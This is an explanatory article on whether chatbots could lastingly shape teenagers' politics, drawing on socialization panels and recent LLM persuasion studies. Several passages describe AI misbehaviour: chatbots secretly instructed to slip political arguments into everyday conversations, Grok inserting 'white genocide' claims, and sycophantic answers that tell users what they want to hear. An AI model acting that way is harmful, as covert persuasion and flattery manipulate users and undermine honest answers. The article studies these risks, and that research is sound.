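# Could conversational assistants durably shape adolescents' political attitudes?

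## What would it mean for a chatbot to shape a teenager's politics?

A chatbot, or conversational assistant, is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that uses a large language model to converse. Many adolescents (ages 13 to 17) now use one every day, and political scientists have long regarded the teenage years as a time when people form political views that they may keep. Two fields of research each address part of the question of whether chatbots can durably shape those views. Research on how political attitudes form and persist dates back to the 1950s. Most experiments on persuasion by language models are from 2025 and 2026, and nearly all their participants have been adults.

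Several stages of development shape a chatbot's answers. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, which teaches it patterns of language and a broad base of information. They then train it further, in part by rewarding answers that people prefer and penalising those they do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls this technique reinforcement learning from human feedback. Finally, the developer or a business using the model writes standing instructions, known as the system prompt, that accompany every conversation.

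Suppose a 15-year-old named Ruth has to write a page of homework on whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15. She asks a chatbot, reads the reply, asks two follow-up questions and writes her page. Whether an evening like this could affect how she votes at 30 depends partly on what a political attitude is.

### Political attitudes and where they come from

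A political attitude is a lasting evaluation of a party, policy, group or institution. Thinking that the minimum wage should rise is an attitude, unlike knowing what it is or finding the subject interesting. Party identification, a person's sense of belonging to a political party, is usually the most stable attitude researchers measure.

Scholars disagree about what party identification is. *Political Socialisation and the Making of Citizens* (Neundorf and Smets, 2016) recounts that researchers first thought of it as an identity, which a child can acquire without the skills to understand politics. Later scholars proposed that it is closer to a judgement that citizens keep revising as governments perform well or badly, above all on the economy. If Ruth has absorbed her party loyalty from her family, much as other children absorb a religion, a clear explanation of wage policy will hardly change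 it. The source of her information has more influence if her loyalty is a judgement based on that information.

Political socialization is the process by which people acquire such attitudes, and political habits, from family, school, peers, media and events. Neundorf and Smets compare it to filling a bookshelf. The shelf is empty at birth and fills through childhood and adolescence with conversations, experiences and (often biased) information. Once it is full, a new book fits only if an old one is removed. A chatbot would be one more source of books, and it would reach Ruth while her shelf still has room, in what researchers call the impressionable years, roughly the mid-teens to the mid-twenties.

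The political scientist John Zaller argues in *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (2012, first published in 1992) that people answer pollsters from whatever considerations are salient at that moment, rather than from finished attitudes. Attitude change is then a shift in the balance of considerations, not a conversion. On this view, if Ruth says an hour after her homework that a $15 minimum wage would cost jobs, she may be reporting the last thing she read. This is a standing worry about persuasion experiments, because most ask their questions within minutes of the conversation.

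### Persuasion and manipulation

Being persuaded is not in itself a harm. A civics teacher hopes that evidence will change students' minds. People usually fear that chatbots will manipulate, which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish from rational persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They use "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour. They define rational persuasion as supplying facts, reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome, so an attempt to manipulate a teenager wrongs her even if her views don't change.

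The line can be hard to apply. Suppose the chatbot gives Ruth five findings about lost jobs and one about reduced poverty, all of them true, and she can check every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that selecting which information to present may still count as manipulation. One influential account it discusses defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. That definition would seem to cover the influence on a 15-year-old who does not know which findings the chatbot left out. However, it excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are visible but which most people would still call manipulative.

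A further difficulty is whether manipulation has to be deliberate. If it does, a lopsided answer that nobody planned is not manipulation. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) leaves open how to judge influence that no identifiable human intention explains. The question matters for blame and for what regulators can forbid, but an accidental tilt can change Ruth's views as much as a planned one. Persuasion experiments mostly measure only how much views change. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot separate the effect of manipulative tactics from the effect of good arguments.

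### The chain from a homework question to an adult's politics

A chatbot can durably shape an adolescent's politics only if four things happen. Political content must come up in the conversation, it must favour a side, the user must accept it at least in part, and the change must last into adulthood.

Ruth's homework meets the first requirement, since her teacher raised the topic. Whether the reply favours a side depends on the chatbot. Most of the experiments test acceptance, and one of them used Ruth's question almost word for word. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had American adults talk with chatbots instructed to argue against raising the minimum wage from $7.25 to $15. Opposition to the rise was 13.6 percentage points higher than among people who had watched an unrelated video or seen a blank page. That is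 a large effect, but the researchers measured it straight afterwards, and their chatbots, unlike Ruth's, had been instructed to persuade.

Such effects can partly fade within weeks. In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a chatbot conversation in favour of cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants moved adults by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later, 0.206 points remained, a little over half. The effect of a persuasive video of a teacher faded at about the same rate, so the loss was not peculiar to chatbots. Ruth won't turn eighteen for three years, which is much longer than the five weeks between these measurements.

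The four requirements multiply. In a made-up example, suppose that 400 of 1,000 adolescents ever discuss a political question with a chatbot, half of those get an answer that leans the same way, a tenth of that half change their view, and a tenth of those changes last to age 30. The chatbot has then altered the adult politics of two people. Making it twice as persuasive raises that to four, and making it ten times as persuasive raises it to twenty, which is still only 2% of the group. If no changes last to age 30, the number is zero however persuasive the chatbot is. Because a low proportion at any step limits the total, a striking result about one step is weak evidence about the final effect.

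This arithmetic oversimplifies in two ways. It assumes each adolescent receives one message once, but years of use would repeat the exposure, and repetition might build on earlier effects or only replace what had already faded. It also assumes the links are independent, which Zaller's theory of opinion gives a reason to doubt. That theory likewise separates receiving a message from accepting it. *The RAS Model*, a test of the theory on Canada's 1988 election, explains that people who follow politics closely are much more likely to receive political messages, while acceptance follows a different pattern. Among adults, the people who bring politics to a chatbot are probably the most engaged, and their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. An adolescent with a compulsory assignment is an exception, because she may discuss politics with a chatbot despite having no interest in the subject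 and few opinions to defend.

Experimenters normally supply the political content, so it is easy to overlook how often it would come up otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a working chatbot, recruited registered voters to use it for everyday purposes, and instructed it to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever an opening arose naturally. They picked the topic because talk of jobs and money offers many openings, and partway through they added economic news and suggested questions to create more. The chatbot still raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues more generally that being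 persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention.

### Routes and outcomes

A developer could deliberately use a chatbot to influence its users' politics. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once. Velez and colleagues see the episode as a crude example of what a company could do less noticeably by changing the system prompt or the training so that a chatbot stresses some arguments and sources over others.

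It could also arise from slant, where the chatbot's answers tend to favour one side though nobody told it to. The text a model learns from may be slanted, and so may the preferences of the people who guide its later training. Experiments on slant look much more like Ruth's evening than a debate. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), participants spent at least three minutes talking with a chatbot about proposals such as extending Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, to everyone. They could ask it to explain the proposal, give pros and cons or debate it with them.

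Reinforcement works differently because a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they appear to believe or want to hear, would push no particular side. If Ruth mentions in her question that her parents run a restaurant and dread the wage rise, she might get the case against it, while a classmate whose mother earns $9 an hour might get the case in favour. Both would become surer of what they already thought. The class average would stay the same, so a study that looked only at averages would find no effect even if the two students had moved well apart.

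Influence varies in its effects as well as its causes. It can change an attitude's direction, meaning whether someone favours or opposes something, or its strength, meaning how firmly they hold it. Most experiments measure direction, but strength matters especially in adolescence, when many attitudes are neither stable over time nor consistent with the person's related views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which a chatbot was instructed either to strengthen or to weaken participants' stated beliefs. Conversations lowered participants' confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no sign that any conversation raised it. That counts against the simplest version of the reinforcement story, though we can infer little from a single conversation about the effects of years of agreeable answers.

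A chatbot could also shape how a teenager forms opinions. Ruth might come away with no new view of the minimum wage but a settled habit of asking the chatbot first and reading no further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust automated output without enough scrutiny. Ruth's habit could outlast any single opinion, and it would leave her more exposed to whatever slant a later chatbot had. Political scientists have good evidence that voting is partly a habit that people form, or fail to form, early in adult life. When Neundorf and Smets reviewed the field, it was still unclear whether other political behaviour works the same way.

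### Reading the numbers

Studies of persuasion often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread, so that results from different scales can be compared. In the experiment on universal basic income, some participants had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved them by 0.36 SD, or about half a point on a five-point scale. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would take a person from the middle of the group to a position ahead of about 64% of it. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion, in which the chatbot slipped its arguments into ordinary conversations, moved people by 0.034 SD, enough to put the same person ahead of about 51%.

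To report an effect in percentage points, a researcher divides people into those who support a proposal and those who don't, then reports how many more in every hundred are on one side. By this measure, the open conversation moved 21 people in a hundred and the stealth campaign moved one, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. There is no fixed conversion between SD and percentage points, because the result in percentage points depends on how many people began near the line between the two groups. Someone who goes from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" adds only to the effect in SD, while someone who goes from "neutral" to "agree" adds to both. Percentage points are also easily confused with points on a scale from 0 to 100. Simon describes a British experiment in which conversations shifted attitudes by about 10 points on such a scale, which is how far the average person moved,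 not how many people in a hundred changed sides.

Without random assignment, these figures would be weak evidence of the chatbots' effects. Suppose a survey found that adolescents who use chatbots heavily are more left-wing than those who do not. The chatbots might be responsible, but heavy users might also have different parents, live in different places or have cared more about politics to begin with. When researchers assign chatbots at random, such differences even out in large groups, and any later difference between the groups is due to either the treatment or chance. Velez and colleagues could check how much difference chance produced because two of their groups had used the same unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. On universal basic income, those groups differed by 0.009 SD.

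Researchers cannot randomly assign 13-year-olds to a decade with or without chatbots, and no study has yet followed adolescents from chatbot use to adult politics. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so a child who began using it at 13 in its first weeks is now about 17. The answer has to come from partial evidence on separate steps. Surveys and usage data help show how often politics comes up, and tests of the models help show whether the replies favour a side. Experiments on whether people accept what chatbots say cover adults over minutes or weeks. The only long records of whether political influence persists into adulthood concern older influences, such as parents, schools, television and major political events, on people who grew up before chatbots existed.

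## When do political attitudes form, and how long do they last?

Long-term studies of how people's politics develop are mostly American, and most begin with people at or near the end of high school. Researchers have used them to test four accounts of how readily political attitudes change at different ages. The accounts have different implications for Ruth, who is 15 now and will be 30 in the 2040s.

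### Four accounts of age and change

According to the early-persistence hypothesis, children pick up basic political loyalties before they understand much about politics, and keep them. *Event-Driven Political Communication and the Preadult Socialization of Partisanship* (Valentino and Sears, 1998) describes this as the view that emerged from the research of the 1960s and 1970s. If this is right, Ruth's party loyalty at 15 would already be about as hard for a chatbot to change as her mother's.

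According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, political attitudes change a good deal in the late teens and early twenties, then settle within a few years and stay settled. The increasing-persistence hypothesis is that attitudes become slightly harder to change with every decade, so a 40-year-old is more open than a 60-year-old. The lifelong-openness view is that people of any age revise their politics as circumstances change. Anthony Downs and V. O. Key made well-known cases for this view in the 1950s and 1960s, arguing that adults keep responding to whatever affects their interests.

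The four models differ in how attitude stability changes with age. Under early persistence, stability is high from childhood onward, and under lifelong openness it stays low. Under increasing persistence, it rises slowly throughout life. Under the impressionable years model, it starts low, rises steeply in the twenties and then levels off. Some researchers add a version in which stability falls again in old age.

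### Separating change from noise

To draw that graph, researchers need panels, which are studies that interview the same people repeatedly. They also need to account for careless answers. Someone who gives different answers two years apart may have changed her mind, but she may also have misheard the question, wavered between "agree" and "strongly agree", or had no opinion either time. If young people answer more carelessly, they will look more changeable than they are.

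In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin separated real changes in attitude from careless errors, using American election panels from the 1950s, the 1970s and 1980. Their method needs at least three interviews with the same people, because it relies on real changes accumulating over time while careless errors do not. Stability is usually expressed as a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the earlier answers don't predict the later ones. Suppose the correlation is 0.60 between the first and second interviews and 0.60 between the second and third. If all the movement is real, the correlation between the first and third should be about 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36. If it is 0.54 instead, most of the movement was error.

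The same reasoning gives an estimate of true stability. If every interview is equally noisy, the noise shrinks every correlation by the same factor, called the reliability. Dividing the first-to-third correlation by the second-to-third cancels that factor and leaves the true stability between the first two interviews. In the example this is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90, and the reliability is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. The attitude was very stable, but it seemed only moderately stable because the survey measured it badly. Krosnick and Alwin fitted more elaborate models on this principle.

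Krosnick and Alwin found that adults aged 18 to 25, the youngest group, changed their attitudes the most. Attitudes were much more stable in the next age group and stayed stable for the rest of life. People over 65 gave less consistent answers, but Krosnick and Alwin used their models to attribute this to noise rather than to a second period of openness. They concluded that the results supported the impressionable years hypothesis and not the increasing persistence hypothesis. Their evidence starts at age 18, so it shows when the open period ends but not when it begins.

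### Presidents and generations

Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, found a way to reach back into childhood without interviewing any children. They treat a voter's party preference as a running tally of the political climate in every year of her life. For the climate they use the president's approval rating in Gallup polls, minus 50, with the sign reversed if the president is a Democrat. Eisenhower, a Republican, had 71% approval in 1960, which makes that year +21 for the Republicans. Kennedy, a Democrat, had 88% in 1961, which makes it −38. They then multiply each year's figure by a weight for the voter's age at the time, and add up the results:

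generational effect = Ω × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₐxₐ)

Here xᵢ is the climate in the year the voter was aged i, wᵢ is the weight for that age, a is her present age, and Ω scales the whole effect for each racial and regional group. The researchers estimated the weights that best fit the presidential preferences of 215,693 survey respondents, born from 1937 onwards, in elections from 1960 to 2016. A 45-year-old interviewed in 2012 was 14 in 1981, when Ronald Reagan's approval averaged 66%, so her generation's later votes help the researchers estimate how much a good year for Republicans matters at 14.

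The estimated weights are close to zero in infancy and rise through childhood. They are highest between 14 and 24, with a peak near 18, and then decline gradually to about zero at 60. Events at 18 count for nearly three times as much as events later in life. If the weights are rounded to 3 and 1, a year under a Republican president with 60% approval would add 30 to an 18-year-old's tally and 10 to an older voter's. By 40 the tally includes all the heaviest years, and Ghitza and colleagues describe a generation's preferred party as essentially locked in by then.

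The full model explains 81% of the variation in voting between groups of respondents. This is not in itself strong support for impressionable years, because voting differs so much by race and region that a simpler model with only those two factors and the election year already explains 74%. The age weights make more difference within each racial and regional group. Among white voters outside the South, they raise the share explained from 29% to 59%. The share rises from 26% to 38% among white Southerners and from 32% to 43% among minority voters, for whom the generational effect is less than half as large as for whites. These figures don't measure how well the model predicts one person's vote.

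Ghitza and colleagues stress that long periods of presidential popularity or unpopularity shape a generation's political attitudes more than any single event does. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be years of answers that lean the same way. However, a popular president also affects a teenager's parents, friends and teachers, while a chatbot's answers reach only the teenager.

### How attitudes crystallize

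The mid-teens matter for forming political attitudes, even though most teenagers pay little attention to politics most of the time. In *Politics Matters*, Sears and Valentino (1997) argue that these attitudes form in bursts, when an event is big enough to get teenagers' attention. They tested this on the 1980 presidential campaign. Interviewers telephoned Wisconsin families with a child aged 10 to 17 in February 1980, again in October, just before Reagan beat Jimmy Carter, and in November 1981. Of the 718 parent-child pairs who began the study, 366 completed all three interviews.

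The researchers measured crystallization, the degree to which an attitude has become stable over time and consistent with related attitudes. An adolescent who likes one Democratic candidate, dislikes another and gives different answers when asked again in the autumn has barely formed a partisan attitude. The measure did not depend on which party a child came to prefer.

In the follow-up paper, Valentino and Sears split the adolescents by how much they talked about politics with family, friends, schoolmates and others. Among the more talkative half, the correlation between successive reports of party identification was 0.55 over the campaign and 0.75 over the following year, even though the second gap was longer. Among the others, it rose only from 0.50 to 0.59. Opinions of the candidates changed more. In February, adolescents' ratings of the four leading contenders showed no consistent partisan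 pattern (a consistency score of 0.00). By October, this score had reached 0.43 among the talkative and 0.26 among the rest, and then it largely stopped rising. Attitudes on race, which was not a prominent issue in that campaign, showed no lasting gain.

Watching television news, reading newspapers, and talking about politics only within the family made little difference to any of this. A chatbot converses, so its influence might resemble that of friends and teachers more than that of the evening news, but this is a guess by analogy. The talkative adolescents also chose to talk, and whatever interested them in the campaign may have crystallized their attitudes as well.

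The same event can strengthen opposite views in different people. PsyPost's *Adolescent Trump supporters and detractors had different developmental experiences during his presidency* (2022) describes a study of teenagers during Donald Trump's first year in office. His young supporters became less aware of inequality and less concerned about racial discrimination, while his young detractors became more aware and more concerned. Similarly, 45% of young Republicans reported becoming more conservative recently and 49% of young Democrats reported becoming more liberal, according to CIRCLE, a research centre on youth politics at Tufts University. A sycophantic chatbot might produce the same pattern.

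### From 18 to 50

The best American source of evidence on how political attitudes last over decades is a panel that began in the spring of 1965 with 1,669 high-school seniors across the country. Researchers interviewed them again in 1973, 1982 and 1997, and 935 people, by then about 50 years old, took part in all four rounds. In *The Persistence of the Past*, Jennings and Stoker (1999) calculated how well people's answers in one round predicted their answers in the next.

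| Attitude | Ages 18 to 26 | Ages 26 to 35 | Ages 35 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party identification | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Feelings towards whites compared with blacks | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Tolerance of unpopular speakers and officials | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Prayer in public schools | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Feelings towards business compared with unions | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Trust in government | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
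| Federal role in school integration | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in later answers that the earlier answers account for. Party identification at 18 therefore accounts for about 25% of the variation at 26, and opinion on school integration for about 3%. Every attitude was less stable between 18 and 26 than afterwards, as the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts. Jennings and Stoker did not correct for noise, so the true stability is higher throughout, but they doubted that a correction would change this pattern much. The last column covers fifteen years and the others eight or nine, so its correlations indicate more stability than a direct comparison suggests.

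Among the students' parents who had at least a high-school education, party identification correlated at 0.81 between the ages of about 46 and 54, well above any correlation their children reached by 50. This may be because stability keeps rising through middle age, as the increasing-persistence hypothesis predicts, or because the older generation was more partisan. *Partisan Orientations over the Long Haul*, Jennings and Markus's earlier analysis of the same panel, found that the younger generation's party attachments were persistently weaker.

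Jennings and Stoker also divided the former students by how politically active they had been between 18 and 26, counting acts such as attending rallies, giving money to campaigns or joining protests. The active half changed parties somewhat more in those years: the correlation between their party identification at 18 and at 26 was 0.46, compared with 0.55 for the inactive half. After 26, however, the active half's views were more stable on most issues. Their opinions at 26 also predicted their later politics better. For example, their opinion on whether the government should guarantee jobs had an average correlation of 0.30 with their party and ideology at 50, compared with 0.14 for the inactive half. In the 2001 version of the paper, Jennings and Stoker conclude that the cohort was impressionable in these years but that not all its members were affected.

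A chatbot might easily change the views of a student like Ruth, who looks up the minimum wage only because she has to. But if she resembles the inactive students of 1965, her views in youth will have little connection to her politics in middle age.

### Two longer records

In the 1930s, the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb began the most famous study of lasting change in political attitudes. He studied students at Bennington College, a small, new women's college in Vermont. Most of the students came from prosperous Republican families, and most of the teachers supported Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The longer students stayed, the more liberal they tended to become. Before the 1936 election, a majority of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, but only about one in seven students in their last two years did.

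Newcomb traced many of the same women around 1960, and again with two colleagues in 1984, when the women were in their sixties. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991) reports that, as a group, they were still clearly more liberal than others of their age and background. This is the strongest single piece of evidence that an influence in the impressionable years can last a lifetime. However, the women had chosen Bennington, and the college had surrounded them with its politics for up to four years. Newcomb also noticed that those who stayed liberal had tended to marry liberal men and make liberal friends. College may have changed their attitudes initially, and their later surroundings may then have reinforced the change.

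In *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, Sears and Funk (1999) analyzed data on 1,272 people whom the psychologist Lewis Terman had selected as gifted children. The participants reported their party identification and ideology four times between 1940 and 1977, from about age 30 to retirement, and both were highly stable. This supports the second half of the impressionable-years hypothesis, that attitudes change little once they have settled. Because the reports began at about 30, we can't tell from them whether the participants held the same views at 15.

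### Doubts about the hypothesis

Researchers have been sceptical about adolescents' political attitudes almost since they began studying them. *The Primacy Principle* (1976), by Donald Searing, Gerald Wright and George Rabinowitz, challenged the assumption that what people learn first about politics lasts longest and shapes what they learn later. Valentino and Sears count all three among the critics who thought that many opinions children give to interviewers are passing "nonattitudes". The 1980 study partly supports the critics, because adolescents' views of the candidates showed little pattern before the campaign.

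It is also unclear whether young people are easier to influence or just have more happening to them. Within a few years they may leave home, start work, change cities and meet a partner. Dinas's *Opening "Openness to Change"* distinguishes this greater exposure from susceptibility, meaning a stronger response to the same event. Young people would be more susceptible because they have less political information to weigh the event against. Sears and Levy's *Childhood and Adult Political Development* suggests other reasons, including that young adults are working out an independent identity and are less anchored in society. If exposure were the whole explanation, a 15-year-old who still lives at home and sees the same friends every day would not be especially open to influence.

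An event that reaches everyone at once is a better test of whether younger people are more susceptible to attitude change. In *Generational Imprints*, Keskintürk (2025) used three surveys from between 2016 and 2022 to study white Americans' attitudes to the police around the killing of George Floyd in 2020 and the protests that followed. Younger people's attitudes changed more than older people's, mainly among Democrats and independents. This supports the idea that younger people are more susceptible, although they may also have seen more of the protests.

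The most serious recent challenge concerns whether people of any age change their minds for good. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models. In the active-updating model, a person's answer today is her previous answer plus whatever has influenced her since, so each change becomes the new starting point:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

In the settled-dispositions model, she has a fixed baseline U. Events push her away from it for a while, and then she returns:

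yₜ = U + vₜ

Three interviews can distinguish updating from fixed baselines. If people who change their answer between the first and second interviews are updating, most should give the new answer again at the third. If they have fixed baselines, their first answer should predict the third as well as their second does, so on a yes-or-no question about half should return to their first answer. Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, in panels from 2006 to 2014. On whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If they all had fixed baselines, about 129 of them would be expected to give the new answer again at the third, and 147 did. The surplus of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, is the evidence of lasting change.

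The result for abortion was typical of the 183 questions. Seventy-five showed no sign of lasting change, and no question showed lasting change in more than 5% of the sample. Of the 108 questions that showed some sign of lasting change, 22 had a fairly consistent difference by age, usually with more change among younger people. For general political outlook, signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30. The method can miss a shift that moves the whole population together, and a survey of adults cannot show what happened before 18. Kiley and Vaisey suspect that most attitudes have settled by 18, which would mean that they were still forming during adolescence.

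In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) argued that such short panels miss slow change, and analysed six long-running ones, including an Australian household panel. Lersch found that people continue to change in lasting ways throughout life, though these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year. Both studies are consistent with adults often giving different answers over time, while lasting change is uncommon but never stops entirely.

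*Socialized to (Dis)trust?* (La Roi, van Alebeek and van der Meer, 2025) tests the same distinction directly on adolescents. It compares two Dutch panels, one of adults and one of secondary-school pupils aged 12 and over, that were asked about their trust in politics and other institutions every year from 2018 to 2022. Adults' political trust had settled, while adolescents were still repeatedly updating theirs. This is the clearest support for the impressionable-years hypothesis that does not depend on American data or on adults' later votes, but four years is too short to show which changes last.

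### Age, period and cohort

Studies that infer the effects of youth from surveys of adults face a further problem. Suppose 25-year-olds are more left-wing than 65-year-olds in a survey this year. They may be left-wing because they are young, and will grow out of it, or because their cohort, the people born at about the same time, grew up under influences with lasting effects. Surveying the same people again in forty years would not settle the matter, because if they had become more conservative, the whole country might have too. Researchers call these age, cohort and period effects. They are hard to separate because birth year always equals survey year minus age, so any two determine the third. For any set of estimates, another set with different cohort effects fits the data equally well.

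Ghitza and colleagues found that white voters' support for the Republican candidate in 2012 fell and rose several times between the ages of 18 and 70, in no obvious pattern. In other recent elections the peaks came at other ages, but when the researchers plotted five elections by year of birth, the peaks and dips lined up. White voters born in 1952, who grew up under Kennedy and Johnson, were 5 to 10 percentage points more Democratic than those born in 1968, who came of age under Carter, Reagan and the first President Bush. To separate the effects of age, birth year and election year, the researchers' model replaces birth year with the presidential approval ratings each cohort lived through. Its estimates of how strongly events influence people at each age therefore depend on the assumptions that approval captures what mattered politically and that 18-year-olds in 1960 responded to it much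 as 18-year-olds did in 2008.

American teenagers may now form party attitudes earlier than they once did. In *Learning to Dislike Your Opponents*, Tyler and Iyengar compared today's American adolescents with those in a 1980 study and found that distrust of the opposing party had risen sharply. Adolescents are now as polarized as adults, especially when they share a party with strongly partisan parents. Some attitudes that took shape during a campaign in 1980 may now be in place before one begins, which would leave less room for a chatbot to alter party loyalty. In countries with many parties, or new ones, adolescents may have no equivalent loyalty to inherit, so American estimates of stability may be a poor guide.

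### What twins add

Twin studies raise the possibility that genes cause some of the change in political attitudes in early adulthood. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that differ between people, so if identical twins are more alike in their politics, genes may be part of the reason. Peter Hatemi and colleagues compared twins of different ages in *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes over a Life Time* (2009). During adolescence, the home that twins shared accounted for most of their similarity, and genetic differences had little effect. From about age 20, when many people leave home, genes had a substantial influence.

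On this evidence, a 20-year-old who drifts away from her parents' politics may be moving towards views that suit her temperament. A nudge at 15 that went against that temperament might not last. This inference assumes that identical twins' politics aren't more alike for other reasons, such as staying in closer touch than fraternal twins do. Temperament may also matter earlier than the twin data suggest, and children may never be entirely without political predispositions. Johnston, Opertti and Keskintürk (2026), in *Values and Political Preferences in Childhood*, surveyed children aged 10 to 12 and found that the values they ranked highest predicted their political preferences. One dimension of those values still predicted their preferences after the researchers allowed for the parents' values and politics.

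### Easily moved, and easily moved back

An attitude that is easy to change at 15 is also easy to change back at 19, so adolescents' openness to influence does not mean that the effects will last. At 15, Ruth is near the start of the impressionable years, and any change has to survive most of a decade in which her other attitudes are shifting too.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much timing could matter. Suppose a conversation shifts someone's view by 10 points, and that 70% of the shift survives each year until age 25 and 95% each year after that. By age 30, about 0.2 points would remain of a shift made at 15, compared with about 5.4 points of one made at 24. On these assumptions, an influence is most likely to last if it comes shortly before 25 or continues throughout the years leading up to it.

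In Ghitza and colleagues' tally, by contrast, nothing decays. A year at 15 stays in the sum for life, and later years can only outweigh it. This is built into the formula, and they did not test it separately. In their account, the cohort born in 1952 leaned strongly Democratic by 1968, when its members were 16. Roughly 25 years of mostly pro-Republican events then neutralised that leaning, although the cohort remained more Democratic than those born just before and after it. The early influence was still detectable as a difference between generations long after it no longer determined which party the cohort preferred.

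### Which attitudes last

Party identification is the most durable political attitude, although Henry and Sears (2009) point out that it does change during adulthood. PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, party identification remained remarkably stable amid Trump's rise* describes three recent American panels in which it held steady through a period of upheaval, including one that asked the same people about their party 24 times. Kiley and Vaisey found that when people do change party, the change is more likely to last than a change in how liberal or conservative they call themselves. They suggest that institutions and other people reinforce public commitments in a way that nothing reinforces private opinions.

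Opinions on particular issues vary widely in how long they last. The more durable ones tend to concern questions that were new and fiercely debated when a generation came of age. For the class of 1965, opinions on legalising marijuana at age 35 had a correlation of 0.60 with those at age 50, compared with 0.48 among their parents over a shorter period. Opinions on issues that few people argue about are much less durable. So is trust in government, for which the correlation over time never rose above 0.34 in the class of 1965.

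The question closest to the minimum wage in the survey of the class of 1965 was whether the government should see to it that everyone has a job and a good standard of living. Answers at ages 26 and 35 had a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.40 between ages 35 and 50, when people's views are supposed to have settled. Experiments with chatbots mostly measure opinions of this kind. If Ruth's homework changes only what she thinks about a $15 minimum wage, the change is unlikely to last into her thirties. The effect would be more likely to last if the homework changed which party she feels she belongs to, or led her to friends who kept reinforcing her new view.

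## Have schools, television or the internet changed young people's politics for good?

No earlier technology worked quite like a chatbot, but schools, governments and broadcasters have often reached many young people with content that might affect their politics. In a few cases researchers have measured the effects years later, usually because some children got a new textbook or television channel before others did. Parents were an influence alongside all of these, so it helps to know first how much they affect their children's politics.

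### What parents pass on

The researchers who began following the high-school class of 1965 also interviewed the students' parents. In *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (1968), Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi compared the students' views with their parents'. The rank correlation between parent and child was 0.47 for party identification. About 59% of students were in the same broad camp as their parents (Democratic, Republican or independent), and only 7% had crossed to the opposing party. Agreement was lower on particular issues, at 0.34 for the federal role in school integration and 0.29 for prayer in public schools. Students barely resembled their parents in cynicism about politics, where the correlation was 0.12.

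In *Politics across Generations*, Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (2009) repeated the exercise after the former students had teenage and adult children, and found much the same pattern. Parents who talked about politics often and held consistent positions passed on more of their views. Children who had adopted their parents' views by the end of school also changed their views less in early adulthood.

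The political resemblance between parents and children weakens after the children leave home. In *Issues and Inheritance in the Formation of Party Identification* (1991), Niemi and Jennings followed the class of 1965 into their mid-thirties. As the children aged, their party could be predicted less well from their parents' party and better from their own opinions on policy, although the parents' influence never quite disappeared.

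Parents have daily contact with their children for about eighteen years, usually have their trust, and in most cases share their genes. Even so, parents' influence on their children's politics is partial and shrinks over time. It would be remarkable if a chatbot used for homework had a larger influence.

### Three years with a different textbook

The nearest precedent for a homework assistant may be a school textbook. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new Politics textbooks for the last three years of high school, with the explicit aim of shaping pupils' beliefs. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the fact that provinces switched in different years to study the effect. In a province that switched in 2008, pupils who had started high school in 2007 kept the old books and took a university entrance exam based on them. Pupils who started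 a year later used the new books throughout.

Two neighbouring year groups might differ for other reasons, so the researchers also compared the same year groups in provinces where both had used the same books. If trust in officials rose by 5 points from one year group to the next where the books had changed, and by 1 point elsewhere (invented figures), they would attribute 4 points to the new books. In the spring of 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates who had left school about one to four years earlier.

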